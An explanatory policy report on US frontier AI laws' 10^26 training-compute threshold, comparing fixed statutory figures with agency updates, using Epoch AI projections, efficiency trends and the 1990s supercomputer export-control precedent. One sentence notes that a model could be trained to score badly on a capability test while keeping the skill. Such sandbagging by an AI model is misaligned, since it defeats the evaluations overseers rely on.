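# Should a US AI Reporting Law Fix Its Training-Compute Threshold in Statute or Let an Agency Update It?

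## What a training-compute threshold is and who can change it

Several US states have passed laws on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, and members of Congress have proposed federal ones. These laws and bills require the companies that build such models to, for example, publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the government. They usually cover a company if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

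After choosing a threshold, the drafters must decide who may change it later. Computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, so a threshold that covers the right handful of models this year may cover far too many in a few years, or miss the ones that matter. A legislature can reserve every change to itself, write in a formula that adjusts the threshold automatically, or let an agency change it, with tight limits or almost none.

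### What the number counts

An AI model is a large set of numbers called parameters. During training, computers feed data through the model and adjust the parameters, and each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications. Training compute is the total number of these operations, not the speed at which the computers perform them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

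In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrate the scale with the Nvidia A100, a chip that AI developers have used widely. At its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, one A100 completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, 10,000 A100s would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations, and a real training run would take longer because chips fall well short of their rated speed in practice. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing would cost roughly $70 million, assuming what they call an optimistic rental price and excluding salaries and earlier experiments. Another Institute for Law & AI paper, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, puts it above $100 million.

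The existing texts differ on which operations count toward these figures, for instance, whether to include the shorter rounds of extra training that follow the main run.

### Why lawmakers chose it

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, uses training compute to determine which companies are "frontier developers." The term covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A foundation model is one that learns from a broad set of data and can adapt to many different tasks. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

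Since a company can enter the class by starting to train, the test has to be usable before the finished model exists. Developers know roughly how much compute a large run will use before it starts, because they plan it around the size of the model and the amount of data and have to reserve the chips and the money. A model's abilities can't be measured until training has produced a model.

Heim and Koessler list several other advantages. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or methods. The threshold is also difficult to evade, because a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same methods generally gets a weaker model. By contrast, a developer could train a model to score badly on a test while keeping the skill the test was meant to detect. Because compute costs money, a high threshold mostly spares universities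 and small firms.

A training-compute threshold is useful only if compute is related to danger. The evidence for that relationship starts with scaling laws, which are regularities observed in past models. As training compute increases, models tend to make fewer prediction errors, and the decline is fairly smooth. Models that make fewer errors also tend to be better at real tasks, but this ability can improve in jumps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Whether greater ability leads to harm also depends on factors outside the model, including how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

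*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, gives newer reasons to doubt the compute proxy. She points out that recent "reasoning" models do much of their computing while they answer a question, which a count of training operations does not include. She adds that developers can derive a small, cheap model from a large one and keep much of its ability.

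Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk but defend using it as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify the government and examine their models closely. The results of that examination would then determine which safeguards a model needs. This seems reasonable when crossing the threshold triggers a reporting duty, because a company loses only some staff time by reporting unnecessarily, much less than it would lose by having to hold back a harmless product. The defence gets weaker as a law attaches heavier duties to the threshold.

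### Two ways for the number to be wrong

A threshold is over-inclusive when it covers models that do not pose the risk the law targets, and under-inclusive when it misses models that do. Maldonado describes over-inclusion as a compliance tax, in which developers pay for risk plans, audits and reports on models that pose no catastrophic risk. Over-inclusion also gives officials more reports to read and less reason to think that any one of them is important.

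Under-inclusion leaves the government without information about a dangerous model. For example, researchers set MegaSyn, a specialised drug-design tool, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents. Such tools can need so little compute that no practical threshold would catch them, and a law limited to general-purpose models would exclude them anyway. The worry for a frontier law is that general-purpose models will come to match today's most capable systems with much less compute. The California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

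Raising the number reduces the first error and makes the second more likely. The passage of time does not settle which way to go, because it produces reasons for both. Heim and Koessler go through them:

- Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold.
- The same improvements, along with cheaper chips, allow smaller organisations to build models that cross the line, which is a reason to raise it if lawmakers want to spare them.
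- Experience may show that models just above the line are harmless, or society may get better at coping with them. Either would be a reason to raise it.

They also note that cheaper chips don't change how dangerous a model of a given size is. A regulator who raises the threshold only because more companies can afford to cross it is therefore accepting more risk in exchange for less paperwork. That may be a sensible trade, but it is a policy judgement that can easily be hidden in a technical adjustment.

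California legislators worried about both errors when writing SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares the bill's two definitions of a covered model. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models above 10^26 operations and, to avoid under-inclusion, any model likely to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance test and, to avoid over-inclusion, required a covered model to have also cost more than $100 million to train. Under this later version, a state agency would have set the compute figure from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure.

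### Statutory and regulatory definitions

That split reflects two kinds of legal definition. A statutory definition is part of an act that Congress or a state legislature has passed. A regulatory definition is part of a rule that an agency has issued, normally under a power granted by statute. An agency can clarify a statutory definition or add detail, but it generally cannot override one. If an act sets the threshold at 10^26 and gives nobody else the power to change it, the figure stays until the legislature passes another act.

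Passing a statute takes more time and political effort than issuing a rule, and a bill can fail at more points. Agencies can also hire specialists and revise their rules more often. But a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is immune to several of the legal challenges that can overturn a regulation.

Drafters who want to keep a number current have these options, alone or in combination:

- Amendment by the legislature: lawmakers pass a new act containing a new number.
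- Indexing: the statute includes a formula that moves the number automatically, for example by tying it to the largest training run so far.
- Advisory update: an agency must recommend a new number at set times, and the legislature may adopt the recommendation or ignore it.
- Agency rule: the statute gives an agency the power to set a new number by regulation.
- Bounded delegation: the agency may change the number only within limits, such as a range or a waiting period, and in the one-way form it may move the number in one direction only.
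- Designation: the number stays the same, and an agency brings a named company or model under the law although it falls below the line.

Designation helps only when the threshold leaves out models that the law should cover. Sexton (2026) notes in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* that EU officials have the power to designate models and that the California and New York laws have no explicit equivalent.

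### How a federal agency changes a rule

An agency with power over the number still has to follow a procedure. For federal agencies the ordinary one is notice-and-comment rulemaking, under the Administrative Procedure Act (states have procedures of their own):

1. The agency publishes the proposed change in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.
2. Members of the public, including the companies affected, send in comments.
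3. The agency responds to the comments and publishes a final rule.
4. The rule takes effect after a further wait, generally of at least 30 to 60 days.

Rules with large enough economic effects also go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that weighs their costs and benefits and coordinates with other agencies. Its review typically adds several months. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, it can take several months to several years to get from the start of notice and comment to a final rule.

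An ordinary rulemaking is faster than many acts of Congress, but it is slow compared with the growth of AI. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If that pace held, the compute used in the largest training runs would grow about sixteenfold during a two-year rulemaking. They recommend that officials consider at least every couple of months whether to change a threshold. An agency could review the threshold that often, but it could not complete an ordinary rulemaking after each review.

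An agency may skip the waiting period, or the entire notice-and-comment process, for "good cause", meaning that the normal steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual 30-day wait in October 2023 for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the comment period by statute, set a deadline for the final rule or exempt the rule from OIRA review. These shortcuts save time but sacrifice some of the public scrutiny that makes a rule easier to defend.

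In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the duty of courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. An agency's redefinition of a statutory term is now legally secure only if Congress has explicitly authorized the agency to make it.

### Where the figures stand in December 2026

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked. Three states have since put it into statutes. California's Department of Technology recommends changes, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that only the Legislature can adopt them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's RAISE Act now follows California's definition of a covered model, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After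 Last-Minute Negotiations* reports. The act also gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). General rulemaking authority would not ordinarily let an agency override a number in the statute, however. Illinois's SB 315 also uses 10^26, as Maldonado notes.

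Congress has enacted nothing comparable. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. The bill was still a proposal on 18 November, when Crowell & Moring published *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). S. 2938, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, that definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

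The EU's threshold is ten times lower and serves a different purpose. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", though its developer may try to show otherwise. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, the most advanced models lay between 10^25 and 10^26, so the European threshold covered models already on the market, while the American one would first apply to the next generation.

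| Text | Figure | Status | How the number changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Yearly advice to Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Number fixed in statute |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Enacted | Number fixed in statute |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | House bill | Agency may only raise |
| S. 2938 | 10^26 | Senate bill | Secretary proposes, Congress approves |
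| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Commission may amend |

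## How a fixed figure of 10^26 operations ages

When President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 figure in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. Developers have since begun to cross it and will do so more often as training runs grow. Better methods also let them build equally capable models with far fewer operations. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year but also misses more of the worrying abilities it was meant to capture.

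### How many models will cross the line

Maldonado warns that a threshold meant for a handful of systems is on course to cover a couple of hundred. Her figures come from *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of notable AI models, defined as those that were state of the art, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or historically important. The first model in the database above 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Epoch's median projection is about 10 such models by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030.

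To estimate how many models will exceed 10^26 operations each year, Epoch first projects that year's largest training run. It multiplies expected spending on the computing cluster by the performance that a dollar of hardware buys and by the length of the run. It then looks at how far models from 2010 to 2024 fell below the largest run of their time, adjusts that distribution for the number of models likely to be near the top, draws a year's worth of models from it, and counts those above 10^26. In the median scenario, past trends continue, with the compute in the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year and the yearly number of notable models growing by 18%.

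| Epoch AI's scenarios | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^26 by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Models per year above a tenth of the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |

These counts are running totals, so they can only go up, but how far is much less certain. Epoch notes that the spread of compute differs so much between years that the choice of base year can change the counts by a factor of two. It also based the scenarios partly on guesses by 13 of its staff, and it did not model better algorithms or the effect of regulation.

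The projection may also be a poor guide to a regulator's workload. It omits models that companies never announce, and it counts a base model and its later versions once. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from V3, so the two are one entry. The count is therefore too low for a law that treats each version separately. But the state laws impose duties on developers, and a company with eight models above the threshold might cover them all in one safety plan. Epoch has left forecasting the number of developers to future work, though that number would be well below 235.

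A legislature could respond by raising the threshold to 10^27. In Epoch's median projection, the first models reach 10^27 about a year after the first reach 10^26, and more than 100 models are above 10^27 by 2030. The higher threshold would roughly halve the number of models covered in 2030, but that number would keep growing.

### Tying the line to the largest run

If the law instead set a relative threshold, covering any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, roughly 11 notable models would qualify in 2030 in the median scenario (last row of the table). Under a fixed threshold of 10^26, the median projection adds about 155 models over 2028 and 2029, or nearly 80 a year. The relative threshold would give officials a far steadier workload.

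A relative threshold would rise with frontier compute, whether or not the models it stopped covering had become any safer. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November), compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Five more years at that pace would raise the threshold about 3,000-fold. A model as capable as today's best would soon fall outside the law, even if it could still help someone build a weapon.

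Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run also has practical problems. One company could raise the threshold for all its competitors with a single oversized run, and the rule requires knowing how large the largest run was. The largest that Epoch AI listed in September 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. A state that adopted the rule on this public evidence would begin by halving its threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25. If the fivefold trend has continued since Grok 4, larger runs have already happened without any public record of their size.

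### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given quantity of training compute buys. Suppose that a capability needs C0 operations today and that the compute needed for it falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it needs

C(t) = C0 / g^t

If progress cuts the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that now requires 10^26 operations will require about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years, because the requirement is divided by 3^4, or 81. If the yearly factor is 6, the divisor is 1,296 and the requirement falls to about 7.7 × 10^22, less than a thousandth of the threshold.

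| Yearly gain (g) | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^21 |

Several estimates of g are close to 3. In 2024, researchers from Epoch, MIT and Northeastern University found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this alongside an estimate of about 3 from open models and a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic.

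Other estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 work, finds published figures from about 1.1 to 300. His best guess is now 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that focuses on the dangers of advanced AI, gives 16 or 60 depending on how one averages the data. It forecasts 20 for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

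### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the gap arises because the two studies measured different things. The 2024 study used models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The MIRI analysis used models from 2023 to 2025 and included the training that follows. It also based its trend on the most efficient model yet to reach each level of ability, so it measures how little compute a developer needs to match what others have already achieved. This catch-up rate seems more relevant to a reporting law, because copying another developer's work doesn't make a dangerous model any less dangerous.

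The data are also poor. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and a test that separates good models from bad ones in one year is too easy by the next. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tried to solve the second problem by fitting 179 models and 38 tests onto one scale of capability. Its efficiency estimates were higher than those of earlier work but broadly consistent with them. Many analyses still rest on a handful of data points, and Ho mentions one fitted line that implied a 30,000-fold gain per year. He also concedes a problem with one of his own papers, which assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given date. A critic calculated that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

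A deeper objection to the formula is that g may depend on the size of the run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 at small scale. These accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others taken from the literature added less than another tenfold. The 2024 study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain. Much of the difference came from innovations that help more in bigger runs, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older design was 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Including such effects, the team put the total gain at about 3,360-fold.

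If they are right, the decay in the table should slow over time, because the gains available to a run of 10^22 operations are smaller than those available to a run of 10^26. However, their experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and they extrapolated the rest, so their result is more a reason to distrust the lower right-hand corner of the table than a correction to it. Ho's upper figure of 50 also can't hold for long. Five years at that rate would reduce the requirement to about 3 × 10^17 operations, which a single A100 chip at its rated speed would finish in 17 minutes.

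For drafting purposes, assuming that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year looks like a reasonable central estimate for pre-training alone, and a low one once post-training and copying are counted. Even if the compute needed only halves each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 1/32 as many in five years.

### Distillation

Developers can produce a capable model with less compute through distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Ho cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took about 3% of the compute. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not hold for newer models. If it did, the student of a 10^26 model would need about 3 × 10^24 operations and would fall far below the threshold, unless the law added the teacher's compute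 to the student's.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer has done this. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled it from American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

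CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reached the same result on narrow cyber tasks. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability. These findings are good evidence that dangerous abilities spread quickly, but weaker evidence about the threshold, because they don't include training-compute figures and the GLM models could be on either side of it.

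### Training after the main run

Developers also improve a model after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Until about September 2024, most developers spent roughly a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on everything after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New techniques for training reasoning models then made the later stage much more productive. Epoch estimates that a developer could cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance, but calls this a rough figure that rests on limited data and varies between tests.

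A compute threshold may not track capability as training methods change. Each GPT model before GPT-5 used more training compute than the last. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5 but still beat it at many useful tasks, including coding. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because doing the same with a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken more time, experiments and data than it had while competitors were gaining on it. These comparisons cover only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5.

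Epoch expected the dip to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months, so it would soon rival pre-training compute, and further increases would then noticeably raise the total. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. On this view, the new techniques caused a large one-time drop in the compute needed for a given ability, and training compute will become a better guide to ability again as post-training grows.

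But post-training continues to improve models without a new base model. Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 to further post-training on the same base, in an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A law that counts only compute from the main training run would treat the two models as identical.

### Compute spent on answering

A reasoning model's training compute doesn't include the computing it does while answering, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that more of that computing makes the model more capable. The same model can therefore be harmless when it uses little computing to answer and worrying when it uses a lot. Distillation and post-training differ because they let a developer reach a given ability with less training. A reasoning model's ability depends partly on how much computing the user is willing to pay for, which no training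 threshold can measure, however often someone revises it.

Reasoning models also make training compute harder for outsiders to estimate. When developers disclose too little, Epoch often estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. It does not do this for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores partly reflect the compute they use while answering.

### What the public knows about models above 10^26

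Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations stops in mid-2025 and has 33 entries. Only two, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. Epoch puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and considers that figure high-precision. It puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but labels that estimate speculative, and the model could have used as little as 5 × 10^25. Adding Grok 4 brings the number of models above 10^26 to three. Epoch gives no estimate for several others, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3.

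It is uncertain whether GPT-4.5's training compute exceeded the US threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch's estimate is 6.4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. A contributor to the online discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates about 3 × 10^24 for two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, and says that GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times more. That implies 3 to 6 × 10^26, well above the threshold. Epoch's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an underestimate of that size would mean GPT-4.5 was above the threshold.

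If Epoch's figure is right, GPT-5, the leading model when it came out, was probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, while Grok 4 was trained with more. Yet Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A compute threshold would have been a poor guide to which of the two was more capable. OpenAI might still have had duties under a law like California's if any of its other models had crossed the threshold.

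Even less is public about the closed models of 2026. Epoch's list ends too early to include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which led its capability index in September. Nobody outside the companies can currently check whether the number of models above 10^26 operations is closer to the median projection of about 30 or the conservative projection of 10. The developers know how much compute they used, so a reporting law could settle this fairly easily.

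### A number meant to last five years

Suppose a legislature set the threshold at 10^26 operations in 2025 and left it unchanged until 2030. The growing number of models above the threshold would be a reason to raise it if the law is meant to cover only a few leading companies, or if officials can't handle more reports. But a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 will benefit from five years of better methods and should usually be more capable than Grok-3 was. If the law is meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger, it should include most of these additional models.

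The evidence on efficiency favours lowering the figure, but lowering it to keep pace would bring a very large number of models under the law. If efficiency triples each year, matching a 2025 model trained with 10^26 operations would take only about 4 × 10^23 by 2030. In May 2025 Epoch already counted at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23. Many of these were ordinary models that used so much compute because their methods were less efficient, and a threshold that low would cover them along with the few that mattered.

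The direction of both trends is close to certain, but neither gives a number that a legislature could responsibly set today for 2030. Epoch's scenarios for the count differ about ninefold. Yearly gains of 2-fold and 10-fold, both within Ho's range, lead to about a 3,000-fold difference after five years in the compute needed for a fixed ability. This uncertainty is a strong argument for having some way to revise the figure, but it doesn't show who should revise it.

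In 2030, an unrevised threshold of 10^26 operations would still be useful for identifying the companies that carry out very large training runs, which will probably reach new abilities first. It would be poor at identifying developers who reach the same abilities a few years later with a hundredth of the compute.

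## Supercomputer export controls: a speed threshold that had to be raised repeatedly

Between 1991 and 2006, the United States used a computing-speed threshold to decide which computers its companies could export freely. Presidents raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold in eight years as ordinary computers got faster, and officials eventually abandoned the measure itself. These controls are the closest technical precedent for the 10^26 figure. Congress wrote a number into a statute and let the President raise it under certain conditions.

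### MTOPS and the country tiers

The controls measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which manufacturers calculated from the machine's design. The government worried that foreign buyers would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, simulate nuclear tests or break codes. The Commerce Department first required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS, and raised the level to 1,500 in 1994, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service study (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

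In January 1996, Commerce replaced the single level with four tiers of countries. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report from the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes them:

- Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence at any speed.
- Tier 2, which included much of Latin America, Asia and Africa, needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers there needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS and civilian buyers above 7,000.
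- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy almost nothing.

Most of the later argument was about tier 3.

### What Congress required above 2,000 MTOPS

The 1996 rules relied on exporters to know who their customers were. Russia then obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and a Chinese military research institute acquired a Sun Microsystems machine. Diamond reports in *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* that such transfers led members of Congress to seek to require government approval for every sale of a 2,000 MTOPS computer to a country of concern.

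Congress put a milder version into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 1998, which President Clinton signed on 18 November 1997. Sections 1211 to 1215 created this procedure for tier 3:

1. A company planning to export a computer above 2,000 MTOPS had to notify Commerce in advance.
2. Commerce and the departments of Defense, State and Energy had ten days to object.
3. If any of them objected, the company needed a licence.
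4. After delivery, the government had to check where the computer was and how the buyer was using it.

For example, a company selling a 5,000 MTOPS computer to a Chinese bank had not ordinarily needed a licence, because the civilian threshold was 7,000 MTOPS. It now had to give notice of the sale, and a single objection would require it to apply for a licence.

Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, warned of a "bureaucratic logjam". The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* countered by citing a Commerce official's testimony that companies were exporting only about two such computers a week. The notices were hardly a burden at that volume, but it would stay low only as long as 2,000 MTOPS remained an unusual speed.

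Congress therefore let the President raise the notice level. He first had to send Congress a report on whether other countries sold computers of that speed, what all the military uses of such computers were, and how those uses affected national security. The new level took effect 180 days after the report. Moving a country out of tier 3 required 120 days' notice.

The drafters overlooked the post-delivery checks, whose threshold also started at 2,000 MTOPS but did not change when the notice threshold did. Congress linked the two thresholds in October 1999. Even so, more than 700 checks in China were outstanding by January 2002, and a Commerce official testified that the backlog included computers no longer advanced enough to need controls.

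### Five increases in thirty months

The table lists each change for tier 3, using dates and levels from McLoughlin and Fergusson, GAO and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002). All levels are in MTOPS. The last column shows the speed of commercially available hardware around the time of each change, or the speed officials expected it to reach within months.

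| Announced | Notice level | Notice level in force | Licence level, civilian buyers | Ordinary hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 2,000 to 6,500 | By 1 February 2000 | 7,000 to 12,300 | Pentium multiprocessor, about 3,800 |
| 1 February 2000 | 6,500 to 12,500 | 14 August 2000 | 12,300 to 20,000 | Two top mass-market chips, 6,000 to 8,000 |
| 3 August 2000 | 12,500 to 28,000 | 26 February 2001 | 20,000 to 28,000 | Four-chip computer, about 24,000 (expected) |
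| 10 January 2001 | 28,000 to 85,000 | 20 March 2001 | 28,000 to 85,000 | Linked PCs, up to about 70,000 |
| 2 January 2002 | 85,000 to 190,000 | 5 March 2002 | 85,000 to 190,000 | 32-chip server, about 190,000 (expected) |
| 3 February 2006 | New measure | Rule of 24 April 2006 | New measure | New desktop in 2004, 6,000 to 12,000 |

The first two hardware figures are rough. The Pentium figure comes from a comparison with the 958 MTOPS Cray used to design the F-22 fighter, a computer with about a quarter of the Pentium's power. The second figure doubles GAO's figure for the fastest single chip in August 2000. Still, a single mass-market chip had clearly passed 2,000 MTOPS within three years of the act. If the level had stayed there, companies would soon have been notifying Commerce about ordinary desktop computers.

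The August 2000 increase ended the distinction between military and civilian buyers. The January 2001 change merged tiers 1 and 2, so computers of any speed could be exported to countries in either tier without a licence.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* uses this history to warn against updating definitions too slowly. The dates support that warning for the notice level, which was nearly always outdated. The White House announced the increase to 28,000 eleven days before the previous increase, to 12,500, took effect. Clinton had already announced 85,000 by the time 28,000 took effect, so the 28,000 level lasted about three weeks.

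Commerce could raise the licence level without the 180-day wait that Congress had imposed on raising the notification level, even though notification was the lighter duty. As a result, in the autumn of 2000 a company could sell a 25,000 MTOPS computer to a civilian buyer in China without a licence, but still had to notify Commerce and wait for objections.

### What the waiting period achieved

Computer companies and their supporters wanted a shorter wait. The U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 3680 IH* and the U.S. Senate's *S 2539* (2000) both proposed cutting it from 180 days to 30. Congress cut it to 60 days in October 2000. McLoughlin and Fergusson say the cut was from 120 days, but that was the period for moving a country out of tier 3. Commerce's notice *High Performance Computer Export* confirms that the January 2001 increase had a 60-day wait.

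A waiting period gives legislators time to judge whether a change is sensible, and GAO was supposed to help. When the wait was 180 days, GAO published its assessment of the July 1999 increase that November, well before the new notice level applied. After Congress cut the wait to 60 days, GAO testified on the next increase five days before it took effect. GAO's report on the 2002 increase appeared in August, five months after the waiting period had ended.

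But the earlier assessment had no more effect than the later ones. Under the act, a new level took effect when the waiting period ended, whether or not the President's report had covered what the law required. Congress could have passed a law to block an increase, but a critical audit had no legal force. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 to keep the 1997 provisions rather than repeal them.

### GAO's criticisms of the increases

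GAO criticised the controls for falling behind technology and the President for raising the levels without good reasons. Both criticisms can be right, because a level can be out of date even when its proposed replacement is a guess.

The industry argued that foreign competitors would take its sales unless the levels were raised. The argument was weak at first. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony based on a September 1998 report, found that tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to those suppliers there. The argument became stronger as mass-market chips improved. By August 2000, the fastest of these chips ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and officials expected one that ran at 6,100 within months.

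The President's reports described this market but said little about security. A 1998 study for Defense and Commerce had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO found only 22 applications in the August 2000 report. The study listed 47 that ran between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the increase opened to civilian buyers. Defense officials told GAO that they had relied on the study because they lacked the resources to do their own review. Yet the study stated that it could not establish which countries could use such computers for which purposes.

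Officials chose a threshold of 28,000 MTOPS because the industry expected to sell an eight-chip computer of 26,000 MTOPS in early 2001. They called such machines "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but as GAO pointed out in testimony in 2000, no law or regulation defined those terms. In *Export Controls* (2001), GAO again judged the next increase, to 85,000 MTOPS, inadequately justified.

The 2002 increase had the weakest evidence behind it. An association of computer companies wrote to Commerce in August 2001 asking for a higher level. The President then predicted in his report that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies that would make them. GAO checked with the companies and found that only Unisys was making such a server (*Export Controls*, 2002). A market research firm had recorded no shipments of the servers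 in the first quarter of 2002. Senior Commerce officials told GAO that the department lacked the resources to assess foreign availability itself, so it had used information from the industry and manufacturers' websites.

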